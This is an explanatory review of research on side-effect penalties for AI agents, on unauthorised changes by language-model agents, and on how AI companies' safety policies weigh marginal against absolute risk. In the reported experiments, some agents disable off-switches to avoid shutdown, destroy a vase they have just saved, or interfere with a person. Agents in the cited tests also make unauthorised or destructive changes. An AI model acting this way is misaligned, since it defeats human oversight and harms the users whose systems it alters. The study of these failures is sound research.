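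| Baseline | Leave the vase | Save it | Save it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −30 | 50 | 26 |
| Inaction | 0 | 20 | 44 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 48 | 46 |

The *starting-state baseline* is the status quo when someone switched the agent on. The vase was whole then, so the agent does best by saving it, and would save it even without the reward of 50. But the baseline treats every other change the same way. In another of the toy worlds, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. Eating is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

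The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. It is a projected baseline with the agent left out. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase breaks in that world, so once the agent has saved it, the intact vase counts as a deviation on every step from 6 to 20. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. A smaller penalty would not prevent this. If the agent loses *p* per step, it loses 15*p* by keeping the vase safe and 3*p* by putting it back, so at any *p* above zero it earns more by destroying the vase it has just saved.

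*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Taking the vase off the belt incurs a one-time penalty of 2, because the vase would otherwise break. After that, the vase is safe by default, so doing nothing incurs no penalty and putting it back would incur another penalty of 2. The agent therefore keeps the vase safe, and it has no reason to touch the sushi.

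The 48 and 46 in the table are for an agent that looks ahead. An agent that compared only the next state would never be penalised, because the vase is still whole when the agent puts it back, and by the time it breaks, nothing the agent could do on that step would save it. That agent would earn 50 whether it kept the vase or sent it off the end of the belt.

### Measuring the deviation

The invented penalty works only if the designer already knows that the vase is what matters. Researchers therefore looked for general measures that don't need a list of valuable objects. One candidate is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But this measure gives all irreversible changes the same score. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can no longer return to the baseline, so breaking another ninety-nine adds nothing to the penalty.

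*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, takes account of every state the world could be in:

*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0), summed over all states *x* in *S*.

*S* is the set of all possible states and |*S*| is their number. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent could get from state *s* to state *x*. It is 1 if *s* is already *x*, 0 if the agent can never reach *x*, and otherwise falls as the number of steps required rises. At the discount used in the experiments, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. For each possible state, the agent works out how much harder it is to reach from the present state than from the baseline. It ignores any state that has become easier to reach and averages the losses. In a simpler, undiscounted version, *R* is 1 for any state the agent can reach, however long it takes.

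Suppose a room contains three vases, which the agent can break but not mend. While the vases are whole, all eight combinations of whole and broken vases are reachable. After the agent breaks one, only four remain reachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. Each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would add 0.5, and breaking the other ninety-nine would add slightly less than 0.5 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with the help of human feedback, because people care much more about some possibilities than others. That could correct the imbalance between the first vase and the rest, but the measure would then depend on someone's values.

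Turner and colleagues proposed an alternative called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal, the agent estimates how much reward it could still collect after taking an action and how much after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total for doing nothing and multiplied by a weight, λ. If the agent could collect 10, 6 and 4 on three goals after doing nothing, and 4, 6 and 5 after some action, the differences add up to 7. Dividing by 20 gives 0.35, and at the paper's usual weight of 0.67 the penalty is about 0.23.

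Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues drew them without any information about what the designer wanted, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour. They argue that this works because the ability to pursue one goal goes together with the ability to pursue many others. An agent that wrecks a factory's equipment, for example, can no longer make any of the things the equipment could produce. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state and only losses of ability are penalised.

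Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because of cases where an agent expects people to switch it off. If the agent prevents this, it becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

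### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in small grid worlds. Besides the sushi and the vase, they used a world in which a box blocks the agent's way. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again. If it takes a slightly longer route, it can still move the box afterwards. The discounted version of relative reachability produced these results:

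| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Usually leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Traps the box |
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Takes the longer route |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back | Takes the longer route |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Takes the longer route |

On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Adding a penalty with the wrong baseline reduced both scores to 0, so the safety measure caused the harm there. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best behaviour. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

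The choice of measure also mattered. With the simple measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline, agents trapped the box under all three baselines, because moving the box in any direction already incurred the maximum penalty. The undiscounted version of relative reachability, which counts only losses, passed the vase test even with the inaction baseline. An agent that has saved the vase can always put it back, so saving it rules out no outcomes and leaves no penalty for the agent to offset. But such an agent also has no reason to avoid reversible disruptions, however inconvenient.

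Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small worlds, containing respectively a crate, a person walking back and forth, an off-switch, a vase on a belt, and a pallet moving towards a person. An agent scored 1 for finishing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect. The agent that used attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline and forecasts of later effects passed all five tests. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt. With the starting-state baseline, it stopped the pallet and disabled the off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues' agents with a starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, so the behaviour evidently depends on details of the program as well as on the baseline.

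These experiments are good evidence that a baseline can create a perverse incentive, because a world of a few squares contains little else that could explain the behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that the successful combinations would work elsewhere, because the agents stored their estimates in tables, most of them had a perfect model of their world, and relative reachability in its exact form requires comparing every pair of states. Turner and two colleagues applied attainable utility preservation to more complex environments in 2020, but those were still simulations.

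### Delayed effects and useful offsetting

Turner and colleagues also tested a simpler agent that compared acting with doing nothing for a single step, and it disabled the off-switch. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so the comparison shows almost no difference between the two options. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent stays on, and future reward is discounted by 0.4% a step, staying on forever is worth 250 and waiting one step before disabling the switch is worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have made it 250.

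To remedy this, the agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for some time, and compares that with what would happen if it did nothing throughout. This comparison detects delayed effects, such as the vase falling off the belt three steps later. But the agent is penalised for a predicted effect when it takes the action that would cause it, and nothing it does later can cancel that penalty.

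*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. A car can have the same problem at a crossing. Once the car is moving, it will hit a pedestrian if it does nothing, so it incurs the penalty for the collision when it accelerates, and braking then counts as a departure from the baseline.

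The inaction baseline correctly gives the agent a reason to shut the door. If the agent had never acted, the door would be shut and the vase inside would be whole, so shutting the door brings the world closer to the baseline. The same incentive makes the agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. People want the agent to shut the door because opening it was only a means to the shopping, and to leave the rescued vase alone because rescuing it was the purpose. Neither baseline distinguishes between means and purpose. A designer who uses the stepwise baseline gives up useful offsetting, and one who uses the inaction baseline has to find another way to prevent harmful offsetting.

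Krakovna and several colleagues suggested such a way in 2020, which was to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. In the invented example, the single reward of 50 would become 3 for every step the vase is off the belt. Keeping the vase safe from step 2 to step 20 then earns 57 and loses 30 in penalties, for a total of 27. Putting it back in step 5 earns 9 and loses 6, for a total of 3, so the agent keeps the vase off the belt.

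Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage it does while the task stays done. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because reward builds up along the way. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The last objection is the most serious, since preventing agents from resisting shutdown was one of the main aims of these penalties. Lindner and colleagues would rather use a causal model to work out which changes follow from completing the task, so that the agent could undo the others. They admit that they only know how to do this for tasks with a definite goal state.

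### When doing nothing is not neutral

Every version of the inaction baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is usually true for a cleaning robot, but a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this problem themselves. If a car on a winding road will crash by default, an agent that spills coffee over the seats incurs no penalty, because the crash would have ruined them anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to specify the default for each kind of task. Forecasts have the same weakness, because an agent that considers jumping has to assume that it will do nothing afterwards, not even land properly.

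Prediction can also make an agent too cautious. Lindner and colleagues point out that small actions have large effects in a chaotic environment, and that an agent with a very good model of physics would foresee them. Crossing a room, for example, might change next month's weather. A heavy penalty would stop such an agent from doing anything, while a light one might let it cause real damage, because the measure does not distinguish a hurricane from a different pattern of clouds.

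Lindner and colleagues illustrate the missing element with a chemical plant. An AI system gets reward for production and loses some for each kilogram of waste, compared with a baseline in which the plant stands idle. One reaction gives off a small amount of toxic waste, and another gives off more waste, mostly oxygen. The system will choose the toxic reaction. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or keeps using that reaction. They conclude that a penalty needs some notion of which effects are good, bad or indifferent, and they regard how to supply one as an open question.

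Turner and colleagues describe the assumption behind each baseline. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was in a good state when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that the world would have continued to develop well without the agent, and the stepwise baseline assumes that it continues to develop well in response to what the agent does. These assumptions are as much about what is good for people as about how the world works. The broken vase is a clear case in which the inaction baseline's assumption is false.

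A defender of the inaction baseline could answer that it is meant to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's, not to describe a good world, and that the designer can use the measure of deviation to assess how bad those effects are. That is a fair description of how the penalty works, and it explains why the agent leaves the sushi alone. But the motorway example shows that separating the effects requires deciding what counts as doing nothing, and the chemical plant example shows that a measure without values isn't enough to assess how bad they are. The designer therefore has to make a value judgement somewhere in the formula.

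### Side effects of language-model agents

Today's agents are mostly language models that send emails, edit files and run programs. No one can list every state of a company's computer systems, let alone compute how easily an agent could get from each state to every other. Work on reward penalties continues in small worlds. *Learning to Undo*, a 2025 paper, describes a penalty that increases the less reversible an action appears to be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker overseers. For ordinary office work, though, researchers and companies now tend to start from what the user has permitted.

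*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of changes the user has authorised, and any other change counts as collateral damage, apart from some routine bookkeeping. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a series, cancelling the whole series is a violation, even though the requested meeting is cancelled too. If a request is ambiguous, the list is empty and the agent should ask the user to clarify.

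The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Among the successful runs, 12.8% included such a change. Ambiguous requests caused much of the problem. The models acted on these requests without asking in 38.8% of runs, although their instructions told them to ask. When requests were clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer models have since replaced both. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, covers a different and more drastic kind of failure. It gives a failure rate of 0.8% for Mythos Preview in a test of destructive actions, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

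A list of permissions handles the vase on the belt easily, because the user asked the agent to take the vase off, never to put it back. The list also requires no forecast or imagined world without the agent. But somebody has to write it for each task, and general penalties were invented to spare designers that work. The list measures obedience rather than harm, so an agent violates it by closing the front door without permission but not by carrying out a harmful instruction to the letter.

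OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, covers both user permission and the older concern about irreversible change. The agent and the user should agree on a scope for the work, including how much money the agent may spend and when it must stop to ask. Within that scope, the agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. For instance, an agent asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them, so that the user can get them back. The document also tells models to default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. Inaction is a sensible default for an assistant that answers questions, but an agent halfway through moving a company's database might do more damage by stopping than by continuing.

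Other developers label the tools that agents use. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action by how well the agent could reverse it. An action with an exact inverse gets the full score, one the agent can only compensate for gets a lower score, depending on what is lost, and one that uses something up or reaches the outside world gets zero. This is close to the measure that failed with the box, and it has a similar limitation, because an email the user wanted to send is as irreversible as one sent by mistake.

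*Revisable by Design* (2026) considers what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a job. Some of the agent's earlier actions may no longer fit, and how hard they are to correct depends on whether the agent can undo them exactly, only compensate for them, or do neither. A better model or plan doesn't make an action the agent has already taken any easier to correct, but better tools can. For example, if a mail service holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, an agent that wrote to the wrong customer can take the message back during that time.

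## AI companies' safety policies and the risk added by one more model

Before AI companies release a new model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and whether people might lose control of it. They then have to decide how much risk is too much, which depends on whether they count *absolute risk*, which is the total risk, or only *marginal risk*, which is the risk a model or action adds relative to a stated baseline.

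In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model. Once it does, the chance of a catastrophic biological attack within ten years will be 10%.

| Baseline | Risk in that world | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 3% | 7 points |
| Only the AI of 2023 | 4% | 6 points |
| The company's previous model | 8% | 2 points |
| A competitor's similar model, already on sale | 9.5% | 0.5 points |

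A company with an absolute limit of 5% could not release the model, while one that allows each model to add one percentage point could release it only if it chose the last baseline.

Absolute risk is harder to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how they would happen. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to estimate it for new kinds of biological weapon. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the company put the chance that a given threat actor would attempt such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. Multiplied together, these come to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten such actors the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the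 overall range Mowshowitz reports. The upper end is 400 times the lower, so a company could not use the estimate to judge whether it had met a limit of, say, 1 in 1,000. It is much easier to give two groups the same planning task, one with the model and one without, and compare their results.

### From open models to single products

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy during a dispute about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run and alter the model. Critics warned that such models would explain how to make dangerous things, and defenders answered that a search engine would too. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that both sides should name a specific threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and present evidence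 of what open models add. Both should also consider how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk, and state any assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

They were comparing a whole class of technology with what people could already use. When a company asks the same question about one of its own products, what people can already use includes its competitors' products. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) define a pre-AI baseline as one that leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies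 and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

A loosely worded baseline can also shift from pre-AI to post-AI over time. Amazon's February 2025 framework sets its baseline at what "other publicly available research or existing tools" provide, and gives internet search as an example. In 2023 that would have been close to a pre-AI baseline. As chatbots become existing tools, the same wording describes a post-AI baseline, and Amazon can pass more dangerous models without changing its policy.

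### How small additions accumulate

Suppose the risk in 2023 is 2%, and a company releases ten models that each add one percentage point to it. The company's policy forbids any release that adds more than two points.

| Release | Total risk | Added since the last release | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
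| 7 | 9% | 1 point | 7 points |
| 10 | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

If the company compares each model with the last one, it can release all ten. If it compares them with the technology of 2023, it has to stop at the third. An absolute limit of 8% would prevent it from releasing the seventh.

The same thing can happen even if no company releases many models. If five companies released two each, every company could truthfully report that each of its models was only a point riskier than the most dangerous one available at the time. Alaga and Chen warn that the combined risk can become unacceptable even though each model looks safe.

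A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. If a competitor has already published the weights of a model as dangerous as the company's tenth, the tenth model still fails the comparison with 2023, even though holding it back would leave the risk at about 12%. A regulator needs the comparison with 2023 to see how much the risk has risen, and the comparison with the competitor's model to see what the company's decision would change. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers have to start preparing early because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

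### Competitors in the companies' frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks describing the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they would apply if their models developed them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, found that at least six of these frameworks referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

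OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has the most detailed conditions. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards is weak by itself. If one company's safeguards stop 60% of dangerous requests, another company could reduce its own from 95% to 61% and still meet the requirement. Most of the protection therefore comes from the judgement about overall risk, which is the hardest condition for an outsider to check.

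Meta's February 2025 framework puts a model at its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means that if two companies each release a model that could enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could still happen with the other. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

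Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. It kept a narrower provision that lets it relax security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This is a reasonable use of a competitor baseline, because a thief gains little by stealing a model equivalent to one that anyone can download for free. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies use the comparison with open models for security, but it is unclear whether they may use it for other safeguards.

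To justify relaxing its safeguards by pointing to a competitor's model, a company has to establish that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Companies know much less about each other's models, and they keep some safeguards confidential. Their errors are also likely to favour relaxing safeguards, since a company under commercial pressure may overrate its own and underrate a competitor's.

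### Anthropic's change of baseline

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

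The standard was absolute, but it had exceptions from the start. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to that risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

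Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the general promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and a list of recommendations for what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It cited a collective-action problem as its reason, but accepted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

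Four revisions followed, and Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4, effective from 8 July, as current on 2 December. The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the industry-wide standard depends on the danger. For help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company expects to meet the standard continuously but does not guarantee it. For AI that can automate research, the standard requires a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models and safeguards in several ways. Mowshowitz objects that the company's security measures still exclude attacks by nation states from their scope.

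Some of the thresholds also contain baselines. The one for new biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace expertise that a team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means, which keeps the baseline from drifting as it does under Amazon's wording.

The threshold for automated research uses two baselines together. In February the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.4 replaces this with two alternatives. One is a set of models that could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is progress at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in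 one, so if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, making progress ninefold, the doubled rate is 81-fold.

The requirement to beat both baselines, the past rate of progress and the rate projected without AI tools, can determine whether the threshold is crossed. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year and would now have slowed to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as projected, since two years at threefold also make ninefold, but no faster than before. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case. It wants to detect the point at which AI research starts to accelerate itself, and a steady trend may simply continue. This aim is coherent, but it means that Anthropic could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching the threshold.

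### Risk Reports and who approves them

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of threat, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after the company's safeguards. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. The report must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

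If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead, it also has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It has to set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also explicitly approve it. This is a useful check, because managers have an interest in believing that their competitors are worse. But it applies only if someone decides that marginal risk played a "major role", and that may well be decided by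 the same managers who made the argument.

Anthropic's latest Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. Mowshowitz welcomes its coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic rated the risks from misaligned AI, automated research and biological weapons as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the misalignment rating was worse than the one the company gave itself in February. Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop AI passed a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz replies that the company cannot be objective about this, although he sees merit on both sides.

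### What Anthropic will do if its competitors act

Appendix A of the policy contains commitments that depend on other companies. It uses the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it still has a significant lead |
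| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. The second doesn't apply if even one company is careless, because it requires strong evidence about every company. Neither of the first two applies if Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

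In November 2026 it became less clear whether the first commitment applied. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the automated research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from its models was then low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling.

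The first commitment covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply before any highly capable model exists. But the filing does not identify the future models or give Anthropic's timeline for them. The commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

### The case for relative standards

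Anthropic argues that people are exposed to the combined risk from all developers, so a company should judge its decisions by their effect on that total. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace of development. The careful one can also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence how governments and other companies behave.

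A hypothetical market shows how strong this argument can be. Three companies share 30 million users. An AI system with full safeguards causes one serious accident per million users, but two of the companies are careless, and their systems cause three per million. The third company has to decide what to do.

| Choice | Third company's users | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep full safeguards and lose most customers | 2 million | 86 |
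| Weaken safeguards slightly (1.5 accidents per million) and keep its customers | 10 million | 75 |
| Copy the careless companies | 10 million | 90 |
| Leave the market | none | 90 |
| Full safeguards at all three companies | 10 million | 30 |

If the third company can't change what the others do, it protects the most people by weakening its safeguards a little. Requiring it to keep full safeguards or leave would cause more accidents. But copying the careless companies is as bad as leaving, so the argument doesn't support that. It justifies a company's presence in the market only while the company remains clearly safer than the alternatives, and only to the extent that stronger safeguards would drive its customers away.

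In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a related reason for taking part. He argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models, and so is not fixed. When many companies can build powerful AI, each one's choices affect the risk. This supports having careful companies at the frontier. It also supports holding each of them to a demanding standard, because on Amodei's account the remaining risk is partly their own doing.

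The argument is weakest where it projects what competitors will do. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But in its Risk Report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic accepts that it speeds up AI development elsewhere. Other developers train models on Claude's outputs and use Claude in their work. Anthropic's research spreads, and its success attracts investment to the whole field. Mowshowitz adds that competitors, OpenAI in particular, push harder when they fall behind. A company that helped to create its competitors' models cannot treat all of the risk from those models as part of the baseline, just as the owners in the workers-and-owners example could not cite falling wages that they were about to cause.

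### Whether several companies' harms overlap

Many people would object that someone else's recklessness is no excuse for one's own. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who is employed at five asbestos mines in turn, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that precautions at that mine would have made no difference, because the other four exposures would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable, and Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims. They add that a company that introduces a safeguard and later removes it will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

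A defender of relative standards can accept this and reply that blame and prevention are separate. Because the harms overlap, one owner's precautions would not have saved the worker, and a safety budget might do more good elsewhere. This reply also weakens Williams and colleagues' comparison with aviation. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. But a badly run airline kills mainly its own passengers, so its failures don't make another airline's precautions less valuable. Guarding one AI system achieves much less if a terrorist can get the same instructions from another.

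The strength of the reply depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, the harms from the two models overlap fully only if attackers know about the less guarded model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may know only the famous model, or may use one model for a step that the other handles badly.

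Accident risks from different companies' models overlap much less. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, another ten million users mean about ten more cases, whatever other companies' chatbots do. The added risk may be worse still for loss of control. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double the probability. If the chances are independent, the total is 1.99% for two models and 9.6% for ten, and it could be higher if escaped systems exchanged code or strategies. A company might therefore have a fair argument for relaxing a filter on information that is already freely available, but almost none for relaxing the controls on its own autonomous agents.

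### Effects on coordination

In the invented market, the outcome with 30 accidents is far better than any that one company can reach alone. A company that compares its choices only with what its competitors are doing now will never find it. If all three companies were careless and one adopted full safeguards, it might lose most of its customers and reduce accidents only from 90 to 86. Each company could correctly conclude that acting alone was hardly worth losing those customers, even if all three would gladly accept full safeguards as a common rule.

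Relative standards can also spread one company's lapse to others. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one company abandons a safeguard, others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, and the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. Because several frameworks contain similar provisions, a single release could trigger many of them at once.

Anthropic makes its stricter commitments conditional on other companies' behaviour. If every developer promised to match the others' safeguards, and could check that the others had them, all three companies in the example could adopt full safeguards without fear of losing customers. Appendix A has this conditional form, but the companies would still need a way to verify each other's safeguards. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties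 to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. In the meantime, independent auditors could review the arguments voluntarily. If third-party governance were binding, an absolute limit would no longer put a careful company at a disadvantage, which would remove the main reason for judging it against careless ones.

A company that justifies weaker safeguards by pointing to its competitors' carelessness therefore ought to be working to end that carelessness. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, the company could lower its safeguards on these grounds only if it also invested significantly in persuading the US government to act. Version 3.4 includes policy advocacy among Anthropic's general aims, but if the company relies on marginal risk, it now has to report only what steps it took, and the policy sets no minimum for them.

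## Bostrom's argument on when to build superintelligence

AI companies' safety policies focus mainly on the harm a new model might do. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives as much attention to what people lose while they wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom, a philosopher, did much to spread the fear that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and he still takes that danger seriously. But he denies that doing without superintelligence is safe, and he calculates how much danger would be worth accepting for the sake of people now alive.

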